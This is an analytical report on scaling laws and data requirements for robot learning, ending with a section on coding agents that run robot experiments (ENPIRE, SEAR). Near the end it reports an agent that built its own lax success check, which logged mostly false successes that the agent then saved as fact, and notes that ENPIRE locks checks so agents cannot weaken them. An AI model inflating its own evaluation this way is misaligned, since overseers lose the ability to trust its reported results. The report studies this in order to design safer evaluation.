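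More recent models need less task-specific data. GEN-1 used about an hour of robot data per task, and Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 83% average success on short, simple tasks after training on five minutes of data for each. These models had new designs as well as more pretraining data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A controlled study by the Toyota Research Institute, summarised in *Physical AI*, found that pretrained models needed 3 to 5 times less task data than models trained on one task alone.

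Generalist's formula for the error after further training is

L(D) = (D_c ÷ D)^α

where D is the number of pretraining trajectories and D_c is a constant. The text of the announcement gives no value for α or D_c. The company can use the formula to forecast its own results, and says it can predict the error on handling clothes after a billion trajectories. Outsiders cannot check that forecast or tell whether halving the error would take 4 times as much data or 1,024 times.

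The formula also implies that enough data would bring the error to zero. *Physical AI* gives a more general form with a minimum error that no amount of data removes. A formula for robots probably needs this minimum, since two skilled people folding the same shirt will make different movements. Suppose the error is 3 units, of which 2 are unavoidable. At α = 0.5, four times as much data halves only the remaining unit, so the total falls to 2.5. That is a reduction of 17%, compared with 50% if there were no minimum.

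Generalist says that quality and diversity matter more than volume, based on a comparison of eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and collection styles. On tasks requiring dexterity, the worst dataset led to about 5% more prediction error than the best. Combining two datasets from one supplier led to about 3% more error than using either alone, but a better result on a second measure of how closely the model's actions matched people's. Generalist doesn't give the datasets' sizes, so this comparison supports its claim much less strongly than the experiments by Lin and colleagues do.

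Although GEN-0's error fell, Generalist acknowledged that the model's performance "was not sufficient to be used in commercial settings", according to The Robot Report.

### EgoScale: from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video

*EgoScale* describes a similar test by researchers at NVIDIA and two universities, using video of people's hands. They pretrained a model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then measured its error in predicting hand and wrist movements in videos it had not seen. Their fitted formula is

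L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

This curve is logarithmic rather than a power law. Each doubling of the data subtracts about 0.002 from the error, whatever the starting point. The fit is very close (R² = 0.9983), but it uses only five points.

The paper defines D as hours, which can't be right, because the predicted error would turn negative at about 2,980 hours. If D is in thousands of hours, the formula gives plausible errors of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.

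The team also trained each version further on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. Most tasks had 100 demonstrations. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, and it had not levelled off. The score gives partial credit. In card sorting, for instance, lifting a single card earns 0.5, so an average of 0.71 does not mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts.

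This is good evidence that human video can improve a robot's performance, because the robot data stayed the same. However, to teach a new task from a single robot demonstration, the team first needed matched recordings of people and robots doing similar tasks with the same camera views. These covered 344 tasks, with about 50 hours from people and 4 hours from robots.

With this stage, the robot folded shirts with 88% success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It unscrewed bottle caps with 55% success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones for each of three bottles. Versions without either the large video collection or the matched stage failed.

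### Does a lower prediction error mean more success?

GEN-0's law and the EgoScale formula both describe prediction error on recordings kept out of training, not whether the robot finishes the job, which is what a customer cares about.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared policies' error on held-out demonstrations with their success on a cheap robot arm that picks up a ball and drops it in a basket. The study trained 82 versions of four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and tested them in 930 attempts on the robot. For every kind of policy, more demonstrations brought lower error and more success. But the number of demonstrations predicted success as well as the error did, and among versions trained on the same demonstrations, those with lower error were no more successful.

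Comparing different kinds of policy by their error was misleading. With 200 demonstrations, policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts across all data sizes. This was partly because Cowling scored some policies on longer stretches of predicted movement, which are harder to get right.

The main cause was that the arm often never moved. The policy with the lowest error failed to move it in 96% of attempts. Its training recordings began with a pause before the operator moved, and cutting out the pause raised success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The recordings used to measure error could not reveal the problem because the operator eventually moved in all of them.

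SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared more fairly than the other policies because Cowling scored them over equally long movements. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. In trials where the arm started moving, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%.

Other studies also find an imperfect link between error and success. Across 50 simulated policies in *WorldToken* (2026), lower error usually went with higher success. In all ten direct comparisons, increasing the data from 1,000 to 2,900 improved both measures. Lin and colleagues found that a training method that used fewer computing resources reduced the error from 0.0060 to 0.0049 but lowered the pouring score from 0.90 to 0.72.

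The two measures can also improve at different rates. When Lin and colleagues fitted power laws to prediction error, the exponents were only 0.08 to 0.32, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the gap in scores. For pouring with new pairs, halving the prediction error would take about 8.9 times as many pairs, while halving the gap in scores would take 3.3 times as many. Prediction error understated the benefit of variety here, but it could overstate the benefit where a policy has a fault like the motionless arm.

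A falling error curve is reasonable evidence that more data helps a given model, especially when results in robot tests improve too, as they did for GEN-0 and EgoScale. However, the curve cannot be used to predict how often a robot would succeed with ten times as much data.

### Extending a curve past the data

Lin and colleagues predicted from their power law that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99, which is 37 times as many as they had tested. They did not test this prediction, which would take about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per pair.

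The prediction depends heavily on details of the fit. With one pair, the fitted curve gives a gap of 1.26, although the largest possible gap is 1. With 32 pairs, it gives 0.12, compared with a measured gap of 0.08. If the curve is shifted to pass through the measured gap at 32 pairs, with the same exponent, the robot would need about 660 pairs instead of 1,191. The pouring curve, which has a smaller exponent, gives about 3,200 pairs for the same score.

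The EgoScale formula cannot hold indefinitely either, because it reaches zero error at about 3 million hours. The slope is published only as 0.003, and rounding alone could put that point anywhere from about 1 million to 15 million hours. Extrapolation also depends on the choice of curve. A power law that matches the formula at 1,000 and 20,000 hours stays within 3% of it between those points, but at a million hours, the size of NVIDIA's Human-1M collection, the power law predicts an error of 0.0081 and the formula predicts 0.0033. The researchers did not extend their formula beyond the measured range.

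*RoboJEPA* (2026) directly tests this kind of forecast, but for world models and with computing power in place of data. A standard power law's predictions had 2 to 3 times as much error as those of a curve whose exponent changes as computing power grows. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* also found that the numbers in the fitted laws depended strongly on the task and the model's design. An exponent measured for one robot model is therefore a poor basis for planning another.

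A scaling law can accurately predict a robot model's error in tests but not in the conditions where the robot will work. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), a scaling law closely predicted a model's error as its training data grew. But models trained without artificially varied images did badly when the researchers changed the lighting and viewpoint of the test images. A company that tests only in its own buildings could therefore predict error accurately there and still underestimate it in a customer's kitchen.

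More data may also run into a limit on precision. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) fits the number of demonstrations N needed for a chosen success rate in simulated tasks such as inserting a peg:

log N = m ÷ (P − c) + n

P is the permitted error in position, c is the finest precision the system can reach, and m and n are fitted constants. If c is 1 mm, m is 2 mm and the logarithm is natural, reducing P from 3 mm to 2 mm takes 2.7 times as many demonstrations. Reducing it from 3 mm to 1.5 mm takes 20 times as many, and to 1.25 mm about 1,100 times as many. Under this formula, no amount of data is enough to reach 1 mm. Adding a wrist camera or using a more skilled demonstrator can lower that limit, so a better sensor may improve precision more than thousands of extra demonstrations.

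Most of these laws describe training before a robot starts work. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that they do not cover a working robot that keeps learning skills from experience and reuses them on later tasks. A fleet that learns this way might need less data for each new job than these laws predict, but testing this would require separate measurements.

*Physical AI* recommends experiments that vary the amount and diversity of data separately while keeping the training procedure and test conditions fixed. It also recommends counting new recordings separately from repeated training on old ones, and checking forecasts from small runs against a large run that was not used to make them. If performance levels off, it advises researchers to look for a missing sensor, a model that is too small or an unsuitable training objective before paying for more recordings.

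## How fast the stock of data can grow

Published estimates of how long it would take to collect enough data for a general-purpose robot range from under a year to 100,000 years. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how fast collection will grow, which hours count and how useful each hour is.

### The largest collections so far

The largest reported collection held 700 robot-hours in 2015 and a million human-hours in late 2026. Because the units differ, the table gives each its own column.

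Two of its rows come from Build AI, a company that films factory workers with head-mounted cameras. Its *Egocentric-100K* has 100,405 hours, averaging seven hours per worker. According to a Labellerr blog post, *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, Build AI had released 10,000 hours a month before *Egocentric-100K* and reached roughly a million in April 2026.

| Date | Collection | Robots practising | Teleoperated | Robots at work | People |
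|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pinto and Gupta | 700 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | QT-Opt | 800 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | RoboTurk, real arms | – | 111 | – | – |
| 2023 | Google's waste-sorting robots | 9,527 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | – | about 2,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | π0 | – | about 10,000 | – | – |
| 2025 | Ambi Robotics | – | – | 193,000 | – |
| November 2025 | GEN-0 | – | – | – | 270,000 |
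| December 2025 | Egocentric-100K | – | – | – | 100,405 |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 | – | – | – | over 500,000 |
| April 2026 | Build AI's later release | – | – | – | about 1 million |
| November 2026 | GR00T 2 | – | 23,500 | – | 413,000 |
| November 2026 | Human-1M | – | – | – | 1 million |

Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many laboratories, so its total in the table may include some autonomous ones. When Generalist announced GEN-0, it said the data came from thousands of "data collection devices and robots", but it later said that people wearing cheap devices had supplied all the pretraining data for both GEN-0 and GEN-1. GEN-1's data includes GEN-0's, so adding up a column would count some hours twice. The table leaves out totals that mix different kinds of hours, such as the more than 200,000 hours that, according to Dong, Dyna Robotics reports.

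The human-hour record rose from 270,000 in November 2025 to about a million in April 2026, if Labellerr's figure for Build AI is right. No collection in the table had clearly passed that by November 2026, so the record doubled about every six months on average over the year. The teleoperation record rose from about 10,000 to 23,500 hours in two years, doubling about every 20 months. Both rates are rough, because they compare different companies and depend on what each one chose to publish. Amin and colleagues mentioned tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations in 2025, so teleoperation may have grown faster than the table suggests.

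### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Goldberg published the best-known estimate in August 2025. It has four steps:

1. Take the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.
2. Convert them into the time a person would need to read and view them, which is about 100,000 years.
3. Compare this with the largest teleoperated dataset, which held about one year of recordings and took under a year to collect.
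4. Assume that collection continues at about one year of data per year. Matching the language model's data then takes 100,000 years.

For the second step, Goldberg cites "commonly-accepted metrics" and a social-media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, without showing the arithmetic. The conversion rates that Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, uses for text give a similar answer. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Sawtell-Rickson assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. For 20 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large recent model, the calculation is

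20 trillion ÷ 1.3 ÷ 300 ≈ 51 billion minutes ≈ 97,500 years

of reading day and night. Text alone is therefore enough to reach Goldberg's figure. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg does describe the 100,000 years as reading time for text only, and expects robots to need even more data because their task is more complex.

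The fourth step matters most. Going from one year of data to 100,000 years takes about 17 doublings, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Potter cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that language-model datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, 17 doublings would take eight and a half years. If the stock doubled every 20 months, as in the teleoperation column, they would take about 28 years.

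Steady doubling is much harder to sustain for robot data than it was for text, because someone has to record every additional hour. The last doubling would add 50,000 years of data, or about 440 million hours. Recording that much in six months would take nearly half a million stations, if each recorded six hours a day, 300 days a year.

The 100,000-year figure is best read as a measure of how far behind robotics was in 2025. Goldberg himself doesn't expect the rate to stay constant, and proposes to raise it by putting robots to work. Ambi's machines recorded 22 robot-years of data in four years, or 5.5 robot-years per year. That is several times the rate in the fourth step, though nearly all of the data shows parcels.

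### Paxton's 0.7 years

The roboticist Chris Paxton reached a far more hopeful figure in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* The target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount of text used to train the language model Llama 2. Paxton assumes that a robot records ten pictures a second and that each one contributes a single useful token, because successive pictures are so alike. A year has 31,557,600 seconds, so

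2 trillion ÷ (10 × 31,557,600) ≈ 6,338 years

for one robot that never stops. Paxton gives 6,377, apparently through a small slip. No robot would collect useful data all the time, so Paxton multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years, then divides by three numbers:

70,000 ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 10 (simulation) ÷ 10 (human video) = 0.7 years

The first division is valid if the robots record different things. A thousand robots repeating one task in identical rooms would produce a lot of data but little variety, and Paxton thinks neither laboratories nor factories are varied enough. Paxton expects collecting varied data on this scale to cost around a billion dollars.

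The two tenfold divisions are more doubtful. Paxton describes the mixture as ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for each year of robot data. That makes 21 years of data, whereas dividing by ten twice assumes 100 years. The two factors of ten would multiply only if developers also made simulated versions of the human video, and if all the resulting data were as useful as robot data. The Qwen team's synthetic robot versions of human videos come close to this, but they added no new tasks or places.

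| Assumption | Years of data per robot-year | Time with 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and human video multiply | 100 | 0.7 years |
| They add up | 21 | 3.3 years |
| They teach the same things, so only one counts | 11 | 6.4 years |
| Neither replaces robot data | 1 | 70 years |

Paxton acknowledges that the benefits may not combine, for example if the hard part is the physics of contact between the gripper and an object. The answer would then be closer to the last row.

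Paxton's factors of ten are also doubtful because they come from the proportions of training data in two experiments, which do not show how much robot data was saved. One experiment used 1,000 simulated demonstrations with 10 real ones, a ratio of 100 that Paxton cautiously cuts to 10. The other used about ten times as much human data as robot data. Similarly, GR00T 2's pretraining used nearly 18 human-hours for every teleoperated hour, but the human-hours did not necessarily replace 18 times as much teleoperation. In the AXIS experiments, adding poorly matched simulated data even lowered success.

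The assumption of one useful token per picture affects the result more than either multiplier. Paxton points out that a model would turn each picture into hundreds of tokens. If 200 of them were useful, the 6,338 years would shrink to 32. The calculation shows that a large fleet could plausibly collect enough data within years, but it cannot give a reliable date because nobody has measured how many tokens per picture are useful.

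### Does robotics still lack data?

Generalist's November 2025 announcement of GEN-0 has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company had 270,000 hours of data at the time and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, a rate it described as accelerating.

Five months later, Generalist had over 500,000 hours. At exactly 10,000 a week, it would have had 490,000 after 22 weeks, so its growth was close to steady addition, with at most modest acceleration. Over time, steady addition falls far behind repeated doubling. At 10,000 hours a week, the company would need about a year to go from 500,000 hours to a million and two more years to reach two million. Going from 500,000 to 100 million would take 191 years. Generalist may have sped up since April, but Li (2026) notes in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that it gave no new total when it released GEN-1.5 in August.

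The claim is true in a limited sense. More recordings would have done little to help Generalist's smallest model, which had stopped improving. Unlike most university laboratories, Generalist can also choose among several suppliers and ways of collecting data.

In Generalist's own results, however, the larger models' error kept falling as the data grew, so they were still limited by the amount of data. Generalist also said that its training system could take in 6.85 years of recordings per day, or about 60,000 hours. At that rate, it could process the entire GEN-0 dataset in four and a half days and a week's new recordings in four hours. Models can learn from repeated passes over the same data, and Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 was still improving after eight months of training. Even so, a company that can process data 42 times as fast as it collects it would probably benefit from collecting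 more.

Catching up with Generalist would take a large workforce. According to Li, Ding Yan, a technology chief at the Chinese company Lumos Robotics, estimates that making the devices would take four to six months. Recording 270,000 hours would then occupy at least about 1,000 people for most or all of a year. That is 270 hours per person, or between one and two usable hours per working day. At the Hubei trainer's rate of three and a half hours a day, the same 1,000 people would finish in under four months.

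Other collectors have announced rates and targets of a similar size. Human Archive's *500hr-samples* gives a rate of more than 2,000 human-hours a week. The Chinese company 黎曼动力, which makes the robot model Riemann-1.0, had trained on 232,000 hours by August 2026 and aimed to collect a million by the end of the year, according to QbitAI's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026). If it had no other data in August, it would have to add about 37,000 hours a week, nearly four times Generalist's announced rate. If each person collected three and a half usable hours a day, five days a week, this would take around 2,100 people.

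Money also limits this kind of growth. Li reports that Generalist has raised over $500 million in total. Human footage costs $88 to $118 per hour with preparation, so the whole sum would buy 4 to 6 million hours, although a company that automates the preparation could get far more.

### One hundred million hours

At the July 2026 forum in Shanghai, Yao Maoqing of AgiBot defined a "ChatGPT moment" for robots as the point when they work as soon as they are unpacked, understand open-ended instructions and do everyday tasks. Dong reports that Yao estimated this might take around 100 million hours of data, enough for a basic success rate of 70–80% on common tasks. Yao also runs Mifeng Technology, which sells robot data, and so has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

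A success rate of 70–80% would be impressive for tasks the robot had never practised, but few customers would accept it. Ma Yecheng of Dyna Robotics said at the same forum that a robot without a high success rate has little commercial value. Even if Yao is right, each kind of job would probably need further data, which could come from robots that keep learning as they work.

The time needed to record 100 million hours by teleoperation follows from the number of stations:

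years = 100,000,000 ÷ (stations × 6 hours × 300 days)

The next table adds the numbers of people and robots involved. An operator who records three and a half usable hours a day, 250 days a year, produces 875 hours a year, so each station needs about two operators. The last column compares the number of robots with the 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide from January to September 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in East Money's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

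| Stations | Time needed | Operators | Share of nine months' shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56 years | 2,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 5.6 years | 20,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 7 months | 200,000 | 263% |

A thousand stations would be easy to equip but would collect data far too slowly. Ten thousand is feasible, since AgiBot alone had built 20,000 robots by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). China's 70 or more training centres would already have about 10,500 robots if each had as many as the Beijing Innovation Center, though that centre may well be larger than most.

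Supplying 100,000 humanoids for data collection would take the industry's entire output for a year and a half at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when makers shipped just over 16,000. Most of the recent growth in shipments, however, came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues. A station can instead use a pair of arms with cameras, for which Allshire and colleagues paid $8,000. At that price, 100,000 stations would cost $800 million, compared with about $4.4 billion for humanoids at the price assumed earlier for a Chinese centre.

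Staffing is likely to be the harder problem. Someone would have to recruit and train 200,000 operators for work that some people leave within weeks, then find them other work seven months later. At the earlier estimates of $29 to $75 per usable hour, 100 million hours would cost $2.9 to $7.5 billion, excluding rent and supervision.

Six recorded hours a day is also optimistic for a station with one shift. In Huxiu's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), Lian He of the simulation company Lightwheel says that a skilled collector who works 8 to 10 hours usually produces usable video for only a third to a half of that time, or between 2.7 and 5 hours. At that rate, 10,000 stations would need between 7 and 12 years instead of 5.6. Output at the Beijing centre appears to be even lower. The hours it has delivered to clients, as reported by Zhang, come to about 200 per robot in total, compared with the 1,800 a year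 assumed in the table, though this leaves out the centre's own projects.

Yao expects the ChatGPT moment for robotics within two years, while the other forecasts at the forum were three to five. Recording 100 million hours in two years by teleoperation alone would take about 28,000 stations and 57,000 operators from the first day.

### Shipment counts and other ways to reach the total

The number of humanoids in the world is uncertain. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipped, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, with over 19,000 of them in China. The highest count is more than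 one and a half times the lowest, which affects the percentages in the station table but not the conclusion that there are enough robots for 10,000 stations and not yet enough humanoids for 100,000.

Robots already in use could in principle supply the hours without any new stations. If all 38,000 humanoids shipped by September recorded six hours a day on 300 days a year, they would produce 68 million hours a year and reach Yao's total in about 18 months. Much of that data would show robots greeting visitors or repeating a routine, so it would be of little use for training a policy to cook or tidy a bedroom.

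People wearing sensors could record 100 million hours without any robots. At 875 usable hours per person per year, this would take about 114,000 people one year. Factory workers who wear cameras during their normal shifts might supply more, because they are doing the work anyway. Human-1M already contains 1% of that total, and growing from there to 100 million hours would take fewer than seven doublings, or a little over three years at one doubling every six months.

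Whether this would meet Yao's estimate depends on which kind of hours Yao meant. Xu Danfei, a robotics researcher at Georgia Tech whose team has gathered about 20,000 hours of first-person recordings, told the forum that human data cannot simply replace robot data. A hundred million hours of human data might therefore have to be combined with several million hours of robot data. At GR00T 2's ratio, that would be about 5.7 million hours of teleoperation, 240 times as much as GR00T 2 used.

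### Why an hour target is hard to check

The table converts all the estimates to hours of useful data. They differ by far more than any uncertainty about robots or staff. Paxton's figure excludes the contribution of simulation and human video. The last estimate is from Zheng Yujing, co-founder of a company that builds data systems for robots, who gave it in the Huxiu discussion.

| Estimate | Useful hours | Basis |
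|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 877 million | time to read and view a language model's training data |
| Yao | 100 million | 70–80% success on common tasks |
| Paxton | 56 million | 2 trillion tokens, ten per second |
| Zheng | at least 0.1 to 1 million | handling objects with vision-language-action models |

If Zheng's estimate of the data needed is right, several companies may already have enough. Goldberg's estimate is nearly 900 times the size of Human-1M. Zheng says such estimates differ mainly because people have different tasks in mind. Lian adds that customers' needs can differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because doing one job takes much less data than building a model that can do anything.

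Peng Pai, co-founder of a company that runs street-cleaning robots, objects to all such targets. In the same discussion, reported by Huxiu, Peng says that none of the numbers has been verified and that many come from converting language-model tokens into hours. Nobody can disprove them either, because nobody has collected that much data. Sawtell-Rickson's conversion of a few trillion tokens gives 100 million hours, which matches Yao's estimate, although Yao may have reached it another way.

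Yao's target is closer to testable than most because it names a success rate. If a robot reached 80% on an agreed list of household tasks after training on 10 million hours, the estimate would be too high. It would be harder to show that the estimate is too low, because if robots still failed after 100 million hours, a defender could say that the recordings were poor or too repetitive. A useful target would therefore also specify the tasks, what kind of recording counts toward the hours, and how many different places the recordings must come from.

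Even current totals are hard to check. EO Intelligence, a Chinese research firm cited by QbitAI, put the world's stock of high-quality robot interaction data at about 500,000 hours. Generalist alone had announced more than that in April, so EO Intelligence must have either missed some collections or excluded much of what companies count. Outsiders can't tell which, because most of the recordings are private.

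Peng's second objection is that hours are the wrong measure of data. A cleaning robot may learn almost nothing from driving 100 km along an empty road at midday, while one plastic bag at a market crossing in the morning rush can reveal that its laser scanner and cameras give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. Peng would judge data by whether a failure can be traced to a cause, how many difficult cases the data contains, and whether other robots can use it in other places.

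Experiments on robot arms support this. In AgiBot's grocery-restocking study, a robot-hour of practice with human corrections raised success nearly 40 times as much as an hour of additional demonstrations. That ratio comes from one task and one starting policy, and it excludes the cost of supervision, but a factor of 40 would matter more than an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 stations.

Guo Junliang, who leads pretraining at the Chinese robotics company Spirit AI, wants to make the scaling curve steeper, with each new batch of data filling a gap in what the model can do. Guo also warns that better pretraining has little commercial value if a robot still needs a large new dataset for every factory it enters. Peng's rule is that a company has enough data for a job when the next batch would cost more to collect and process than the improvement is worth. That point differs between jobs and changes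 as collection gets cheaper, so it can't be given as a single number of hours.

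## Experiments in which AI agents run robot research

A team can try to get more out of each hour of robot time by changing the training method, the success check or the way the robot practises, instead of collecting more recordings. In 2026, several groups gave this work to *coding agents*, language models that can edit files and run commands. These agents write training code, start robot trials, read the logs and revise the method. They can change how the robot learns, whereas the language models in AutoRT only chose what each robot should try next.

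### An agent's working cycle

Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, describe the cycle for a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk on rough ground:

1. The agent reads the logs and looks for signs of what went wrong.
2. It picks one explanation to test.
3. It edits the training code or the settings.
4. It starts one or more experiments.
5. It stops runs that have frozen or are clearly failing, and starts others.

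The agent ran more than 70 experiments in fourteen rounds, while a person chose the broad topics. Early runs kept freezing. Changing the memory settings and simulating fewer robots didn't help, and the agent then found that the freezes occurred on ground with boxes or stairs. On smoother ground and with new rewards, its best policy kept going until the time limit in 97% of runs, though smoother ground is also easier to walk on.

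Most of these runs simulated 4,096 robots at once, and a simulator can reset instantly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that on real hardware, an agent's proposal can be judged only by running another physical experiment.

### ENPIRE: people prepare the station, then leave

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, let coding agents run such experiments on eight real stations, each with two arms, its own computer and its own agent. The work has two stages. In the first, people guide an agent while it writes three things for each task:

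- **Safety limits.** The arms must stay within a set region. Leaving it counts as a failure and triggers a reset. The gripper also limits its force, so a bad contact stalls the arm instead of breaking something.
- **A success check.** People supply a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and say how accurate and fast the check must be. For a zip tie, the agent wrote a program that looks from two cameras to see whether the strap has passed through the head.
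- **A reset.** The arms put the objects back themselves. To save time, the reset often leads straight to the hardest moment, such as holding a pin just above its hole.

The agent cannot edit these programs afterwards, so it cannot raise its score by weakening the check.

In the second stage, the agents work unattended. They read published research, choose a method and test it on the robot. The method can be fixed rules, imitation of demonstrations, reinforcement learning or a combination of these. The agents share code, so an agent can copy an idea that worked at another station.

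The real-world tasks included pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), putting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in its socket and cutting a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues compared agents from OpenAI (Codex running GPT-5.5), Anthropic (Claude Code running Opus 4.7) and Moonshot (Kimi Code running Kimi K2.6).

All three agents solved Push-T in simulation using hand-written rules. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to friction and movements that vary between trials and between robots. For the later tasks, they encouraged the agents to use learning methods as well as rules.

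In one pin-insertion run, the agents tried more than 80 ideas in a few hours, and a handful produced most of the progress. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page attributes a gain of 10.8 percentage points to keeping the reinforcement-learning policy close to demonstrated actions, and 3.8 to mixing demonstrations into its training data. The agents chose the methods themselves, but the ones that helped most still used demonstrations.

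### A 99% success rate with eight tries

The headline result is a 99% success rate, but an attempt counts as a success if the robot finishes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the rate would be

1 − (1 − p)⁸

which reaches 99% when p is only 44%. The tries are not independent, because the robot continues from wherever its last failure left the objects, so the true rate per try could be higher or lower than 44%. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes matters in real use. That is reasonable for a pin that can be tried again, but less so for a dropped glass, and a robot that needs several tries also works more slowly.

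For pin insertion, the agents had to reach 50 successes in a row. Such a streak shows with 95% confidence that the success rate, again counting retries, is above about 94%.

### Why eight robots were not eight times as fast

| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Speed-up | Robot-hours, one robot | Robot-hours, eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 2.5 | 5 | 16 |
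| Pin insertion | over 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | at least 2.25 | over 1.5 | about 5.3 |

The larger fleet finished sooner but occupied the robots for more than three times as many hours in total, and the robots were idle for much of that time. Xiao and colleagues measure *robot utilisation*, the share of the research time during which a robot is carrying out an experiment. Utilisation fell as the fleet grew because the agents spent more time reading and summarising each other's work. Token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to fleet size up to four robots, then much faster from four to eight.

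*Amdahl's law*, a formula from computing, describes work that can only partly be shared out. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and N robots divide the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

For Push-T, a speed-up of 2.5 with eight robots gives s = 0.314. With unlimited robots, the second term disappears, so the speed-up would be at most 1 ÷ 0.314, or about 3.2. The original five hours would fall to about 1.6 hours at best. The same calculation for pin insertion gives a limit of about 2.7.

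These limits hold only if the law applies, and two measurements can't show that it does. The one-robot time sets the scale and the eight-robot time sets s, which leaves nothing to test the formula against. A power law, in which the speed-up equals N^0.44, fits the same two points and has no limit at all:

| Robots | Push-T time, Amdahl's law | Push-T time, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 hours | 5.0 hours |
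| 4 | 2.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 8 | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 64 | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.6 hours | 0.2 hours |

Xiao and colleagues also ran four robots, but the two curves differ by only 17 minutes there, and a lucky idea could easily save an agent more time than that. Rounding also affects the limit, which would be 2.3 if the true times were 4.5 and 2.25 hours, and 4.5 if they were 5.5 and 1.75 hours.

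The law also assumes that the total amount of work stays the same, but in ENPIRE, extra agents added work by reading each other's code, and a very large fleet could become slower. A faster language model would shorten the part of the work that cannot be split among robots.

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports two similar comparisons on a toast-making task. Two Codex agents in two environments took 9.2 hours to match the score that one agent reached in 14.2, which would imply a maximum speedup of 3.4 times. Four Claude Code agents took 4.9 hours, compared with 13.7 for one, which would imply a maximum of 7 times. The four agents also scored much higher, 92.2 against 63.3, with a smaller budget of attempts. Such different limits for the same task suggest that neither is a fixed property of robot research.

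### SEAR: learning or just trying more often?

A robot's success rate can rise because an agent has learned something or because it made many attempts and kept the luckiest one. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes using seven language models, 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. In most tests, the agent wrote a program that controlled the robot directly, without training a neural network.

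The team compared one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long. On the hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol typically had its first success after 21 minutes, and three 40-minute sessions did slightly better than one two-hour session. Kimi K3 needed 88 minutes for a first success. It scored 30% in long sessions and 6% in short ones, most of which ended before it had submitted any program.

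Agents could also save useful code and notes for later tasks. This helped most when a model succeeded sometimes but not reliably. The effect depended heavily on what the saved material contained. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% with no saved material, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with material that Claude Opus 5 had written.

Mistakes carried over as well. In one run without an outside judge, an agent built its own success check from 16 attempts. The check then recorded 699 successes, 91% of them false, and the agent saved its conclusion as a fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%. This supports ENPIRE's practice of having people approve the check and then locking it.

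In another part of the study, agents trained π0.5 on successful attempts that their own programs had produced in simulation. On the hardest tasks, the trained policy scored 20.8% where it had fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94.0% where it had 300 or more. Part of this gap arises because easier tasks yield more successes. But the amount of data still limited the result, even with an AI agent choosing the training method. Agents that used the second half of a session to collect more data gained about four times as much as agents that retrained on the data they already had.

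### Practice scenes and test scenes

In the physical tests, the SEAR agents controlled two arms and had up to 12 hours per task. They had to put a banana in a bowl, solve Push-T, stand a cup upright, stack blocks and spell "SEAR" with letters. They also had to learn to reset the scenes. After the agents had practiced, an operator set up ten new scenes for each task. The scores below give half credit for partial success, and the stacking scores measure the height of the tower. Practice figures are for the fixed programs. In the last column, the language model watched the scene and chose commands during the test. Those results come from separate practice runs and five scenes per task.

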